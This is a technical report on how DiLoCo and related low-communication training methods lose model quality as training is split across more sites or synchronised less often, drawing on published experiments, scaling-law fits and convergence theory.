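# How low-communication training degrades as the number of participating sites rises

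## How one model is trained at several sites, and what counts as degradation

Low-communication methods train one AI model on chips at several sites, which exchange results only occasionally. In ordinary training, every chip exchanges results with the others at every step, so in practice the chips must all be in one data centre or connected by very fast links. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a few dozen or a few hundred steps, and then the sites combine their copies. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues presented in *DiLoCo* (2023).

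Such methods interest anyone whose chips are in more than one place. They also bear on proposals for size caps, which would limit how much AI computing power one facility may hold. But the finished model usually gets worse as developers divide the same amount of computation among more separately trained copies. How much worse depends on what researchers hold fixed and what they compare the model with, and published experiments differ on both.

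### A training step, and why it needs fast links

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the weights over many steps. In each step the computer takes a batch of text, lets the model predict every next token, and scores the predictions with a loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. It then calculates the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up a little. Finally it moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, takes as a starting point,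 the rule is:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is a noisy estimate because it is computed from one batch rather than all the text, and a larger batch reduces the noise. Most of the language-model experiments on DiLoCo use AdamW, a more elaborate update rule that scales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients.

Evaluation loss is the same score on text the developers kept out of training. Lower is better. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.71 is a perplexity of about 15.

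Data-parallel training spreads each step over many chips. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a copy of the model and calculates a gradient on its share of the batch. All of them then average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. This averaging requires a lot of network traffic. For a model with 10 billion weights, at 16 bits each, one gradient is 160 gigabits. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, estimate that a model of that size needs 0.8 seconds of computation per step. Sending the gradient once in that time requires a bandwidth of 200 gigabits a second.

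In their simulation, data-parallel training of this model needs a link of about 105 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing half the time. Synchronising every 100 steps cuts that to 1.4 gigabits a second. In a separate simulation, described in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) found that data-parallel training needs 100 to 300 gigabits a second, depending on model size, to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. For comparison, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, measured 0.13 to 0.94 gigabits a second between rented machines in Canada, Finland and two US states.

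### One round of DiLoCo

DiLoCo keeps M replicas, each a full copy of the model that trains on its own between synchronisations. A replica normally occupies one site, though several well-connected sites could share one. Within each replica, the chips still use data-parallel training.

1. Every replica starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each replica takes H ordinary training steps, called inner steps, with AdamW on its own portion of the data. Nothing passes between replicas, and because they process different text their weights drift apart.
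3. Each replica m subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with: Δₘ = θ − θₘ. This difference is its outer gradient, or pseudo-gradient.
4. The replicas average their outer gradients into a single Δ. This is the only exchange in the round.
5. An outer step changes the shared weights, using a rule called Nesterov momentum. A buffer b carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. It becomes μb + Δ, and the shared weights become θ − η(μb + Δ), where the new value of b goes into the second formula.
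6. All replicas replace their weights with the new θ and begin again. They keep their own AdamW records, which they never share.

As Charles and colleagues note, the outer gradient is generally not the gradient of any function, but the outer step treats it as one, and this works well in practice. The original experiments used an outer learning rate η of 0.7, a momentum μ of 0.9 and H = 500. Many later experiments use H = 30.

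Suppose a model has a single weight, now at 10, and two replicas. After H inner steps, one replica has moved the weight to 8 and the other to 9. The outer gradients are 2 and 1, and their average is 1.5. The buffer started at zero, so it becomes 1.5, and the update is 0.7 × (0.9 × 1.5 + 1.5) = 1.995. The shared weight moves to 8.005, and both replicas restart from there. If they finish the second round at 7.005 and 7.405, the average outer gradient is 0.8, the buffer is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.15, and the update is 0.7 × (0.9 × 2.15 + 0.8), or about 1.91. The shared weight lands near 6.09, further along than either replica got, because the update still includes momentum from the first round.

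Local SGD, the older and simpler method, would have put the weight at 8.5 after the first round, the plain average of 8 and 9. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (Khaled, Kale and colleagues, 2025) fits both methods into one template, in which local SGD is the case with SGD inside each replica, an outer learning rate of 1 and no momentum. If H is also 1, local SGD is exactly data-parallel SGD. This equivalence fails for AdamW because its update is not a simple multiple of the gradient, so averaging after the update gives a different result from averaging before it.

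### Two ways of adding replicas

A developer who goes from one replica to eight can keep the total number of training tokens fixed, along with the global batch, which is the number of tokens all replicas together process in a step. Each replica then takes as many steps as before, but its local batch is one eighth the size, so it sees one eighth of the data. Alternatively, each replica can keep its full batch, which makes the global batch eight times larger. Training then uses either eight times the data and computation in the same number of steps, or the original amounts in an eighth of the steps.

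*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) calls it well known that, in the first arrangement, performance falls steadily as replicas are added to a fixed training budget. In *LACCO* (2026), for example, DiLoCo's loss on a model of 134 million parameters rose from 2.941 with two replicas to 3.143 with 16. Part of that rise may come from using the same settings for every number of replicas, since Charles and colleagues found that more replicas require a higher outer learning rate.

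The original DiLoCo paper used the second arrangement to test different numbers of replicas, and the results look good. Douillard and colleagues started with a 150-million-parameter model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training, then trained each replica for another 64,000 steps at an unchanged batch size. The table compares those runs with ordinary training that used more computation. Each DiLoCo replica trained on its own cluster of similar text, but splitting the text at random gave much the same results.

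| Run | Data and computation after the first 24,000 steps | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one worker | 1× | 16.23 |
| DiLoCo, M = 4 | 4× | 15.18 |
| DiLoCo, M = 8 | 8× | 15.02 |
| DiLoCo, M = 16 | 16× | 14.91 |
| DiLoCo, M = 64 | 64× | 14.96 |
| Ordinary training, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 15.30 |
| Ordinary training, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 14.72 |

In the first four rows, the model improves with each increase in M. But each increase also adds data, which would have improved the model without any splitting. In the last row, for example, ordinary training with eight times the steps took eight times as long but beat every DiLoCo run, including the one that used 64 times the data. The one-worker figure is the same as the ordinary baseline's, so the improvement from one to four replicas seems to also include the effect of switching to DiLoCo's outer step.

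Jaghouar and colleagues saw something similar when they plotted their runs against total computation instead of steps per replica. Runs with several replicas were less efficient than data-parallel training at first. At 44,000 steps, eight replicas gave a significantly worse model than data-parallel training with the same total computation. By 88,000 steps the two were almost level, with perplexities of 13.73 and 13.68.

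*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) derives the same split for a simplified DiLoCo, with plain SGD at both levels, on a linear regression problem. If each replica keeps the same batch size, the noise in the combined update falls as 1/M, where M is the number of replicas, and adding replicas always helps. If the total batch size stays fixed, the noise grows with M. Noise from a single inner step still averages out as well as it would in one large batch, but the terms that compound noise from s inner steps grow as M to the power s − 1.

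The second arrangement tests whether spare sites are worth adding to a run. The first measures how much the model degrades when a given amount of computation is split, which matters to a developer spreading a fixed stock of chips over more facilities. Some experiments don't fit neatly into either arrangement. Charles and colleagues, for example, fix the total tokens but search for the best global batch at each M, which grows roughly as M to the power 0.34. At eight replicas, the best global batch is about twice as large as for a single replica, so each replica's share is about a quarter of what a single replica would use.

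### What to compare with

Even with computation held equal, whether the eight-replica run in the table counts as degraded depends on the baseline. Converted from perplexity, its loss is 0.7% lower than that of ordinary training with the larger batch and 0.8% higher than that of ordinary training with more steps. It is 2.8% lower than that of the one-worker run, which used an eighth of the computation. The large-batch baseline is easier to beat because, beyond a certain size, a larger batch wastes data by removing noise that was no longer doing much harm. Charles and colleagues found that data-parallel training deteriorates quickly as the batch grows, so they gave it its own best batch size, which makes the comparison more demanding.

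DiLoCo with one replica (M = 1) has nothing to average and saves no communication between sites, but it still takes a momentum step every H steps. This makes it a different optimiser from AdamW, and often a better one. Charles and colleagues found that it beat data-parallel training at every model size they tried, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, attribute most of DiLoCo's strength to this momentum step and found that the method works best with a single worker. They estimate that AdamW alone would need 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation to match it in their large-scale runs. Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs*, report a much smaller saving of at most 6.3% in training steps on a model of 160 million parameters.

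Comparing DiLoCo on eight replicas (M = 8) with data-parallel AdamW mixes the harm from splitting with the benefit of the outer momentum. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports both baselines needed to separate these effects, for a model of 178 million parameters. Data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.881 and DiLoCo with one replica reached 2.869, so the eight-replica run is 2.4% worse than the first and 2.8% worse than the second. These two penalties are close, but they would differ more if the gains that Kallusky and colleagues report hold for big models. A developer with one large site can use the momentum step too, so a penalty measured against data-parallel training would then understate what that developer loses by splitting.

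The choice of inner optimiser raises the same problem. Belilovsky and colleagues ran DiLoCo with several alternatives to AdamW and compared each with data-parallel training under the same optimiser. With one of them, SOAP, a model of 512 million parameters trained with 64 replicas reached a loss of 2.649, which is 3.4% higher than the 2.563 reached by data-parallel SOAP. It is only 0.1% higher than the 2.646 reached by data-parallel AdamW, so a comparison with AdamW would suggest that splitting the run 64 ways caused almost no degradation.

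The usual measure, which Horoi and colleagues also use, is the percentage by which the split run's evaluation loss exceeds that of data-parallel training:

penalty = 100 × (loss of the split run ÷ loss of data-parallel training − 1)

Both runs must have the same model size and total number of tokens. If the inner optimiser is not AdamW, the data-parallel run should use that optimiser too. A negative penalty means the split run did better.

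Even a penalty of one or two per cent matters, because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. In the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data-parallel runs, loss is proportional to model size raised to the power −0.0953, with 20 training tokens for every parameter. Lowering the loss by 1% on that curve takes a model about 11% larger and 11% more tokens, or roughly 23% more computation. If the split run improves with scale at about the same rate, a 1% penalty corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.23, meaning that the split run needs 1.23 times the computation to match the data-parallel run's loss.

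## Why averaging more separately trained replicas gives a worse model

Averaging the replicas' outer gradients partly cancels the random differences between them and keeps the movement they share. This cancellation does no harm in itself. With plain SGD and a simple enough loss, a developer could split a fixed batch among any number of replicas and get the same model as data-parallel training. Language-model training falls short of this for two main reasons. AdamW rescales each replica's gradients before they are averaged, which distorts them more as they get noisier. The replicas also take H steps from increasingly different positions before they next synchronise.

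### Shared and independent movement

Each outer gradient is the sum of two parts, Δₘ = S + Nₘ. S is the movement a replica would make on average from the shared starting weights. Nₘ is the remainder, which depends on the text replica m happened to draw and averages to zero over all possible draws. Belilovsky and colleagues start their analysis of DiLoCo from the same split.

Averaging leaves S unchanged. The M remainders point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up to M|N|². Dividing the sum by M divides its squared length by M², which leaves |N|²/M. The independent part therefore shrinks by the square root of M, and

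typical length of the averaged step = √(|S|² + |N|²/M)

Suppose the shared part of each replica's outer gradient has length 1 and the independent part has length 3. The whole outer gradient then has length √10, or about 3.16. Averaging makes the step shorter only because it reduces the noise. The average has length 2.35 with two replicas, 1.46 with eight and 1.25 with 16.

That calculation assumes every replica keeps its full batch. If the global batch stays fixed at B, each replica has a local batch of B/M, and the noise in its gradients is √M times as large. With plain SGD and small movements, the independent part of each replica's movement also grows by a factor of √M, and averaging then shrinks it by the same factor. The table continues the example, and its last column gives the cosine similarity of two replicas' outer gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles,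 −1 if they are opposite). In this model, the similarity equals |S|²/(|S|² + |N|²).

| M | Averaged length, full batch per replica | Each replica's independent part, fixed global batch | Averaged length, fixed global batch | Similarity of two replicas, fixed global batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 3.16 | – |
| 2 | 2.35 | 4.24 | 3.16 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 1.46 | 8.49 | 3.16 | 0.014 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 12.00 | 3.16 | 0.007 |

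With a fixed global batch, the individual replicas look worse as M rises, but their average has the same signal and noise as before. This simple account therefore predicts no penalty, so the measured penalty must come from something it leaves out.

### AdamW and noisier gradients

AdamW divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, which noise increases. Suppose a weight has true gradient g and gradient noise σ at the global batch size B. With M replicas, each using a local batch of B/M, AdamW divides by roughly √(g² + Mσ²), so the part of the step that the replicas share is about g/√(g² + Mσ²). With g = 1 and σ = 3, it falls from 0.32 with one replica to 0.12 with eight and 0.08 with 16. These figures are calculated from AdamW's formula, not measured, and they ignore AdamW's smoothing of gradients over time.

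Averaging M replicas shrinks some weights' steps more than others. The step barely shrinks for a weight with a strong gradient and little noise, but it shrinks by a factor of nearly √M if the gradient is mostly noise. The averaged update therefore points in a different direction from the data-parallel update, and a higher learning rate can't correct this because it scales every step equally.

Belilovsky and colleagues derive exact formulas for a simpler optimiser, which uses only the sign of each (suitably rotated) gradient entry and moves a fixed distance. AdamW without memory of earlier gradients would also move by signs. If the noise is normally distributed and a is the signal-to-noise ratio at the global batch, the expected movement is 2Φ(a) − 1 in data-parallel training and 2Φ(a/√M) − 1 with M replicas, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

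With 16 replicas, an entry with a = 0.1 moves 25% as far as it would in data-parallel training, and one with a = 3 moves 55% as far. Multiplying the step by √16 = 4 corrects the first entry but moves the second more than twice as far as it should go, so no single learning rate suits both. Averaging does not remove the distortion because it is the same in every replica.

For Adam (AdamW without weight decay), the same paper proves an upper bound on this kind of error in a single step. The bound is proportional to (1 − β₂)(M − 1)σ², where β₂ is the fraction of its running average of squared gradients that Adam retains at each step. The proof assumes that all replicas start the step with the same weights and optimizer state. The actual error may grow more slowly with M than the bound does. The bound suggests giving Adam a longer memory, by raising β₂, as replicas are added.

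The best evidence that AdamW is a large part of the problem comes from an experiment in which Belilovsky and colleagues trained a 178-million-parameter model, averaging the replicas' weights after every step (H = 1) with no outer momentum. The weights had no time to drift apart, and with SGD the result would have equalled data-parallel training. With AdamW, the loss rose from 2.880 for data-parallel training to 2.932 with eight replicas and 3.157 with 64.

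At H = 30, with outer momentum, the same paper reports 2.952 for eight replicas and 3.208 for 64. Roughly 70% of the increase at eight replicas, and 85% at 64, was already present at H = 1. These shares are rough because the two sets of runs used different outer steps, which can matter a lot. With Muon, an inner optimiser that evens out the strength of a weight matrix's update across directions, 64 replicas did worse at H = 1 (3.417) than at H = 30 (3.099). Drift can't explain that result, and the paper's tentative explanation is that Muon suits one outer step better than the other.

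Horoi and colleagues describe the harm as interference between the replicas' updates. They compare it to model merging, in which developers combine several separately fine-tuned copies of a model into one. Merging also gets worse with more copies and longer fine-tuning, which matches what happens when M and H rise but doesn't explain why. In one test with eight replicas, shrinking only the strongest directions in the averaged outer gradient lowered the loss from 2.950 to 2.894, while strengthening only the weakest ones lowered it to 2.931. A few overly strong directions therefore seem to cause much of the harm.

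### What convergence theory proves

Most of the older theory concerns SGD, which doesn't have the problems that AdamW does. Stich proved that local SGD can match the convergence rate of data-parallel SGD if H grows no faster than √(T/M), where T is the number of steps each worker takes at a fixed local batch size. Quadrupling the number of workers, M, therefore halves the longest interval, H, that the guarantee covers.

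The theorem assumes a smooth, strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. It also assumes that gradients stay below a fixed size and that all workers draw from the same data. A language model's loss is not convex, and its replicas normally use AdamW. Even where the assumptions hold, two methods with the same convergence rate can differ by a constant factor, so the theorem does not rule out a penalty of one or two per cent.

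To find out whether local steps are worth taking, Woodworth, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?*, compared local SGD with large-batch SGD that communicates just as rarely. Both methods compute M × H gradients in each round, but the large-batch method computes all of them at the shared weights and then takes one big step. They proved that local SGD is better for quadratic losses. For convex losses in general, it is sometimes better, but they constructed a problem on which it is worse.

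The difference comes from variation in the loss's curvature. On a quadratic loss, the curvature is constant and the gradient changes linearly with the weights, so the average of the replicas' gradients equals the gradient at their average position. Where the curvature varies, that equality fails, and noise can push all the replicas off course in the same direction. Averaging cannot remove an error they share. Here too, the assumptions (a convex loss, SGD and noise of bounded size) exclude language models. The baseline also differs from the one for the penalty, since data-parallel training synchronises at every step.

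Agarwala compares several workers with one worker at the same total batch size. More workers produce more noise even though the regression loss is quadratic, because the sampling noise in regression is larger when the model's remaining errors are larger. If noisy early steps leave a replica with larger errors, its later gradients in the same round are noisier too. Data-parallel training averages out much of the early noise before it can have this effect.

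Going from 2 workers to 16 multiplies the noise that compounds over two inner steps by 8 and the noise that compounds over three by 64, though both terms are tiny when the inner learning rate is small. At H = 1 no noise compounds, so the number of workers makes no difference, which again suggests that AdamW caused the degradation in the H = 1 experiment.

Agarwala proves that convergence slows as workers are added when the data vary equally, or almost equally, in every direction, which is far from true of text. The analysis also suggests that dividing the inner learning rate by √M and multiplying the outer one by √M, where M is the number of workers, would partly reduce the slowdown. In simulations this kept the training curves for different numbers of workers close together until M or the learning rate became large. A small network trained to recognise handwritten digits behaved similarly.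 Agarwala says the theory's main weakness is that it assumes the loss surface has a fixed shape, whereas in real networks the curvature changes during training.

### How similar the replicas' outer gradients are

Douillard and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between replicas' outer gradients in their experiments on Streaming DiLoCo, a variant that synchronises one part of the model at a time. The similarity started at about 0.1, stayed close to 0 for most of training and ended at about −0.1. Larger models had lower similarity. The first layer had clearly higher similarity than the other layers at every model size.

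A similarity of 0.1 means that the independent part is three times as long as the shared part, as in the example above. At a similarity near 0, almost all of the outer gradient is independent. Values below 0 don't fit the simple model, since |S|² can't be negative. So late in training, either the replicas' random parts are related or the replicas no longer have the same expected movement. Their expected movements could differ because each replica keeps its own AdamW state from round to round.

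Low similarity is a poor predictor of degradation, since these models were good despite it. With a billion parameters, two replicas and H = 30, Streaming DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.48, against 2.49 for data-parallel training. One possible explanation is that the loss barely changes along most of the billion directions in which the weights can move. Random movement spread over all those directions can make up nearly all of the outer gradient's length and still do little harm, while a small part shared by the replicas lowers the loss. This would also explain how similarity can fall as models grow while the penalty, in most experiments, falls too.

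In the original DiLoCo experiments, however, Douillard and colleagues found that with eight replicas and randomly split text, the outer gradients became more similar towards the end of training, as the learning rate fell to zero. When each replica had its own cluster of similar text, only the spread between replicas grew. With clustered text, outer gradients were also less alike with eight replicas than with four, presumably because narrower clusters differ more from one another. The two papers used different numbers of replicas and different intervals, and the original runs began from a partly trained model, so it is unclear why similarity rose at the end in one case and fell in the other.

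### Longer intervals between synchronisations

The number of inner steps, H, is the second source of drift. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, give a bound that shows how it works, building on a result by Khaled and colleagues. Assume SGD, a convex loss and a small enough inner learning rate η. The noise-free part of a gradient step then never pushes two replicas further apart. The noise, with variance σ² in each replica, adds at most 2η²σ² to their expected squared distance at each step. After H steps,

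average squared distance between replicas ≤ 2η²σ²H

so the distance itself grows no faster than the square root of H.

The Streaming DiLoCo paper (Douillard et al.) notes that too small a synchronization interval H produces short, noisy outer gradients, while too large an H lets the replicas drift apart.

Horoi and colleagues measured the effect of the synchronization interval H using eight replicas of a 178-million-parameter model. They tuned the settings separately for each interval, which makes this the cleanest sweep of H. The penalties are relative to a data-parallel loss of 2.881.

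| H | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.950 | 2.4% |
| 60 | 2.957 | 2.6% |
| 120 | 2.976 | 3.3% |
| 240 | 3.008 | 4.4% |

Making the interval between synchronisations eight times longer added two percentage points to the penalty. In the same paper, using eight times as many replicas (64 instead of eight, at H = 30) added 8.5 percentage points. Belilovsky and colleagues likewise concluded that the number of replicas and the choice of inner optimiser matter far more than the number of inner steps.

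Lengthening the interval between synchronizations (H) also raises the loss more when there are more replicas (M). Douillard and colleagues trained Streaming DiLoCo models of six sizes, from 35 million to one billion parameters, with two or four replicas and with H = 30 or 100. Increasing H from 30 to 100 raised the loss by an average of 0.02 with two replicas and 0.033 with four. The individual losses are given to only two decimal places, so each difference is imprecise, but the increase was larger with four replicas at all six sizes.

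*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports much larger penalties at long intervals. Koneputugodage and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of web text. The table converts their perplexities into penalties and adds the approximate number of outer steps in each run. Global batch size is measured in sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| M | H | Global batch | Data-parallel perplexity | DiLoCo perplexity | Penalty | Outer steps |
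|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 512 | 17.53 | 18.65 | 2.2% | 190 |
| 8 | 500 | 512 | 17.53 | 22.67 | 9.0% | 38 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 512 | 17.53 | 28.17 | 16.6% | 19 |
| 16 | 100 | 512 | 17.22 | 19.99 | 5.2% | 190 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,024 | 18.17 | 20.91 | 4.8% | 95 |

Doubling the replicas from eight to 16 more than doubled the penalty, whether each replica's batch was halved or stayed the same. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The data-parallel runs labelled M = 8 and M = 16 with a batch of 512 should be equivalent, but their losses differ by 0.6%. The inner and outer learning rates also stayed fixed across runs, although the best outer rate depends on M.

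Drift alone doesn't seem to account for the collapse at H = 1,000. The largest distance between the replicas' weights and their average rose from 65.5 at H = 100 to 148.1 at H = 500 and 204.2 at H = 1,000, roughly in proportion to the square root of H. Koneputugodage and colleagues also measured how much the replicas' predictions differed from those of the averaged model, on a scale from 0 to 1. This disagreement peaked at 0.21 for H = 100, 0.26 for H = 500 and 0.27 for H = 1,000. It barely changed between H = 500 and H = 1,000, but perplexity rose by 5.5. A more likely cause is that 19 outer steps are too few to train a model well with settings chosen for many more. Longer training helps at H = 100, where the penalty with eight replicas fell to 1.6% after 30 billion tokens.

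The same measurements support the argument about AdamW. Going from eight to 16 replicas with a fixed global batch halves each replica's batch and doubles the variance of its gradients. Under SGD, the bound would allow the distance between replicas to grow by 41%. The measured peak distance grew by only 5%, from 65.5 to 69.0. One would expect this if AdamW keeps the length of each step about the same, with noise replacing some of the signal.

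The paper's main purpose was to test incomplete averaging, which requires less communication. In gossip methods, each replica averages with a randomly chosen partner instead of with all the others. With M replicas, one round of pairing leaves, on average, a fraction (M − 2)/(2(M − 1)) of the squared disagreement to carry over into the next round, which is 43% with eight replicas and 47% with 16. Incomplete averaging harms the model more as replicas are added. At H = 100, replicas that exchanged both weights and outer gradients only in pairs reached a perplexity of 19.37 with eight replicas, against 18.65 for DiLoCo's full average. With 16 replicas, pairwise exchange reached 22.24 against 19.99 for the full average, and the peak distance between the replicas' weights and their average rose from 235 to 546.

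### Whether larger models tolerate longer intervals

Charles and colleagues, at Google, found that infrequent synchronisation does less harm to larger models. The Streaming DiLoCo results from Douillard and colleagues, also at Google, partly support this. Splitting training across replicas did less harm to larger models, but those models showed no clear gain in tolerance for a longer synchronisation interval. With two replicas and H = 100, the penalty fell from 1.4% at 35 million parameters to 0.4% at four billion. The extra loss from using H = 100 instead of H = 30, however, was about 0.8% at both 35 million and one billion parameters.

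Koneputugodage and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that larger models seem to tolerate long intervals less well. In their experiments, raising H to 1,000 had only a small effect on a 160-million-parameter model but clearly hurt models with 600 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

The comparison is weak because the smallest model was trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the two larger ones on general web text. The choice of text evidently mattered, since DiLoCo sometimes beat data-parallel training on WikiText but never on the web text. The intervals were also ten times as long as the longest in the Streaming DiLoCo grid, with no retuning. For intervals of up to 100 steps, the Google results are the better guide. At H = 1,000, the 1.5-billion-parameter model may have done poorly because it had only 19 outer steps, rather than because of its size.

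## Two to eight replicas: the measured penalty and how it changes with model size

The most thorough measurements for up to eight replicas come from Charles and colleagues' study of scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from quantities such as its size. With eight replicas, the penalty fell from 3.9% for a model of 35 million parameters to 1.1% for one of 2.4 billion. With two replicas, it was small at every size. It is less clear whether the penalty disappears in still larger models, because the fitted formulas predict that this happens at a smaller model size than the largest training runs support.

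### How the Google study measured the penalty

Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text. They used 20 tokens per parameter, which came to 48 billion tokens for the largest model. This ratio comes from earlier research on how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. At each size they ran data-parallel training with AdamW, and DiLoCo, synchronising every 30 steps, with M = 1, 2, 4 and 8.

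They tuned every combination separately. The search covered inner learning rates spaced by a factor of √2, global batch sizes spaced by a factor of two, and five outer learning rates from 0.2 to 1.0. They widened the range if the best result lay at its edge.

Separate tuning matters because the methods have different optimal batch sizes. According to the study's fitted formulas, the best global batch at 2.4 billion parameters is about 3.5 times as large for DiLoCo with eight replicas as for data-parallel training. With the total tokens fixed, the eight-replica run then takes less than a third as many steps. The ranking can reverse if both methods use a large batch. As the batch grew, data-parallel training became worse than DiLoCo with two and four replicas, and eventually worse than DiLoCo with eight.

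The table gives the penalties, recalculated from the published losses.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 90 million | 3.167 | −0.2% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.2% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.7% |
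| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

With eight replicas, the penalty roughly halves each time the model becomes ten times larger, and this rule fits all seven sizes well. The pattern is less regular with two replicas, where the penalty stays between 0.1% and 0.2% from 180 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then turns slightly negative. The negative value comes from a difference of 0.003 in loss between two single runs, so it is better read as a tie than as a win for DiLoCo.

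Part of the improvement with size comes from the outer momentum step, which helps even with one replica. The advantage of one-replica DiLoCo over data-parallel training grows with model size, from 0.1% to 0.4%. Relative to one-replica DiLoCo, the penalty for eight replicas falls from 4.0% at 35 million parameters to 1.5% at 2.4 billion. Splitting therefore does less harm to larger models, but the penalty falls more slowly than in the table.

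### Whether other experiments agree

Horoi and colleagues ran the closest replication and found almost the same penalties. They also used 20 tokens per parameter and H = 30, but trained on different web text and kept the global batch fixed.

| Study | Parameters | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 180 million | +0.2% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| Horoi and colleagues | 178 million | 0.0% | +1.0% | +2.4% |
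| Charles and colleagues | 550 million | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.7% |
| Horoi and colleagues | 512 million | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.6% |

Belilovsky and colleagues found penalties of 2.5% and 1.7% for eight replicas at the same two model sizes that Horoi and colleagues used. The two papers share three authors, so they count as one independent check of the Google figures.

The loss seems to rise faster without retuning, as in *LACCO*, where the 134-million-parameter model got 3.0% worse between two and eight replicas. In the Google study, the loss rose by 2.6% at 90 million parameters and 2.1% at 180 million over the same range. *NoLoCo* (2025) reports the same overall pattern for both DiLoCo and a method that never averages all the replicas at once. Perplexity was usually a few per cent worse than with data-parallel training, and the gap was larger for small models and for more replicas.

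Charles and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the synchronisation interval, H, and the amount of text. They varied H from 1 to 300 steps and retuned only the outer learning rate. Every model had its worst loss when it synchronised at every step, and among longer intervals the loss rose with H. The best outer learning rate also rose with H but hardly changed with model size, so a developer can tune it on a small model.

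Developers often train a model on much more text than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer takes less computation to run than a larger one. Charles and colleagues therefore repeated some runs with 4 and 16 times as many tokens, for data-parallel training and for DiLoCo with up to four replicas. On a logarithmic scale, the curves of loss against computation were nearly parallel. The penalty for two or four replicas therefore seems to depend little on the length of training, although this test did not include eight.

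### Whether the penalty vanishes in larger models

To predict the loss of larger models, Charles and colleagues fitted a separate power law to data-parallel training and to each value of M:

loss = A × N^α

N is the number of parameters. A sets the height of the curve, and α, which is negative, sets how quickly the loss falls as the model grows. DiLoCo's curves start higher when there are more replicas, but they also fall faster, so each one eventually crosses the data-parallel curve. The crossing point is

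N = (A for DiLoCo ÷ A for data-parallel)^(1 ÷ difference between the two exponents)

For four replicas, the ratio of the two A values is 19.762 ÷ 18.129, or about 1.09, and the exponents differ by 0.0039. Raising 1.09 to the power 1/0.0039 gives about 4 billion parameters. The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for each M.

| Method | A | α | DiLoCo overtakes data-parallel at |
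|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 18.129 | −0.0953 | – |
| DiLoCo, M = 1 | 18.363 | −0.0961 | 9 million parameters |
| DiLoCo, M = 2 | 18.768 | −0.0969 | 2.5 billion |
| DiLoCo, M = 4 | 19.762 | −0.0992 | 4.0 billion |
| DiLoCo, M = 8 | 21.051 | −0.1018 | 9.7 billion |

Small changes in the exponents move these crossing points a lot because the curves are almost parallel where they meet. The paper gives the exponents to four decimal places, and rounding alone could put the crossing for four replicas anywhere from 2.3 to 7.2 billion parameters. For eight replicas, the range is 6.8 to 13.8 billion.

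In a direct test, Charles and colleagues trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with data-parallel training and with one, two and four replicas, but not eight. The next table compares the measured penalties with those implied by the separate power laws. Rounding the exponents could shift each prediction by about 0.2 percentage points.

| Method | 4 billion, predicted | 4 billion, measured | 10 billion, predicted | 10 billion, measured |
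|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | −0.5% | −0.22% | −0.6% | −0.19% |
| M = 2 | −0.1% | −0.18% | −0.2% | −0.19% |
| M = 4 | 0.0% | +0.27% | −0.4% | +0.29% |
| M = 8 | +0.6% | not run | 0.0% | not run |

(For four replicas at 4 billion parameters the paper prints +0.18%, but its losses of 2.230 and 2.224 give +0.27%.)

The prediction for two replicas held up. Four replicas were predicted to catch up at 4 billion parameters and move ahead at 10 billion, but they stayed about 0.3% behind, the same as at 2.4 billion. Their penalty therefore stopped shrinking over a fourfold increase in model size.

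Compared with one-replica DiLoCo, four replicas were 0.65% worse at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.50% worse at 4 billion and 0.48% worse at 10 billion, so splitting did not become more harmful as models grew. However, the advantage of one-replica DiLoCo over data-parallel training shrank from 0.4% to 0.2%.

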